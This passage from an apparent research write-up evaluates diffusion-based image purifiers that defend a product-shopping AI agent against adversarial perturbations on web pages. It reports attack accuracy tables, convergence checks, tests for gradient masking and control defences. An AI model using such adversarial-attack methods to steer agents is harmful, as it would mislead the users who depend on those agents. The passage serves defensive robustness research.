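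| Test | Pages | Accuracy, Divide-and-Conquer | Accuracy, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the purifier | 60 | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Main attack | 60 | 57.5% | 50.8% |
| Convergence check, 60 updates | 20 | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Convergence check, 180 updates and a restart | 20 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbation limit 8/255 | 10 | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Perturbation limit 24/255 | 10 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
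| Perturbation limit 128/255 | 10 | 30.0% | 35.0% |

On 20 pages, the longer attack lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer and by 15 points for uniform noise (three pages, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 30 points). The main attack had therefore stopped too early against at least one purifier, even though its gradients were exact. Its result of 50.8% is probably too high, but the check cannot show by how much. Both purifiers scored far better on these 20 pages than on the full set of 60, and the paper does not explain why.

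Testing with larger perturbations checks for gradient masking. If raising the perturbation limit does not help the attacker, something other than the limit is stopping the attack. Accuracy changed little between 8/255 and 24/255, but each page counts for ten points, so small changes would be hard to see. At 128/255, accuracy fell sharply for both purifiers, which shows that the attack can benefit from a much higher limit.

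Accuracy was still 30% to 35% at that limit, but this is not clear evidence of masking. On these pages, the attacker cannot change the photo of the correct product, so the agent can still find it. Nonzero accuracy would be suspicious for an ordinary classifier, because a change of 128/255 is enough to turn any photo into uniform grey.

The researchers also re-evaluated the adversarial pages with 32 fresh noise draws, and accuracy stayed within 2.6 points of the original results, so lucky draws are unlikely to explain the attack's success. At the end of the longer attack, using eight draws per update instead of two left accuracy unchanged for uniform noise and lowered it by 2.5 points for Divide-and-Conquer.

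The controls were simpler defences that lowered accuracy on clean pages by about as much as the purifiers did. Once the attacker knew about the defence, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with Gaussian noise but no diffusion model. Both purifiers stayed above 50% under the same 60-update attack, so denoising gave protection that added noise alone did not.
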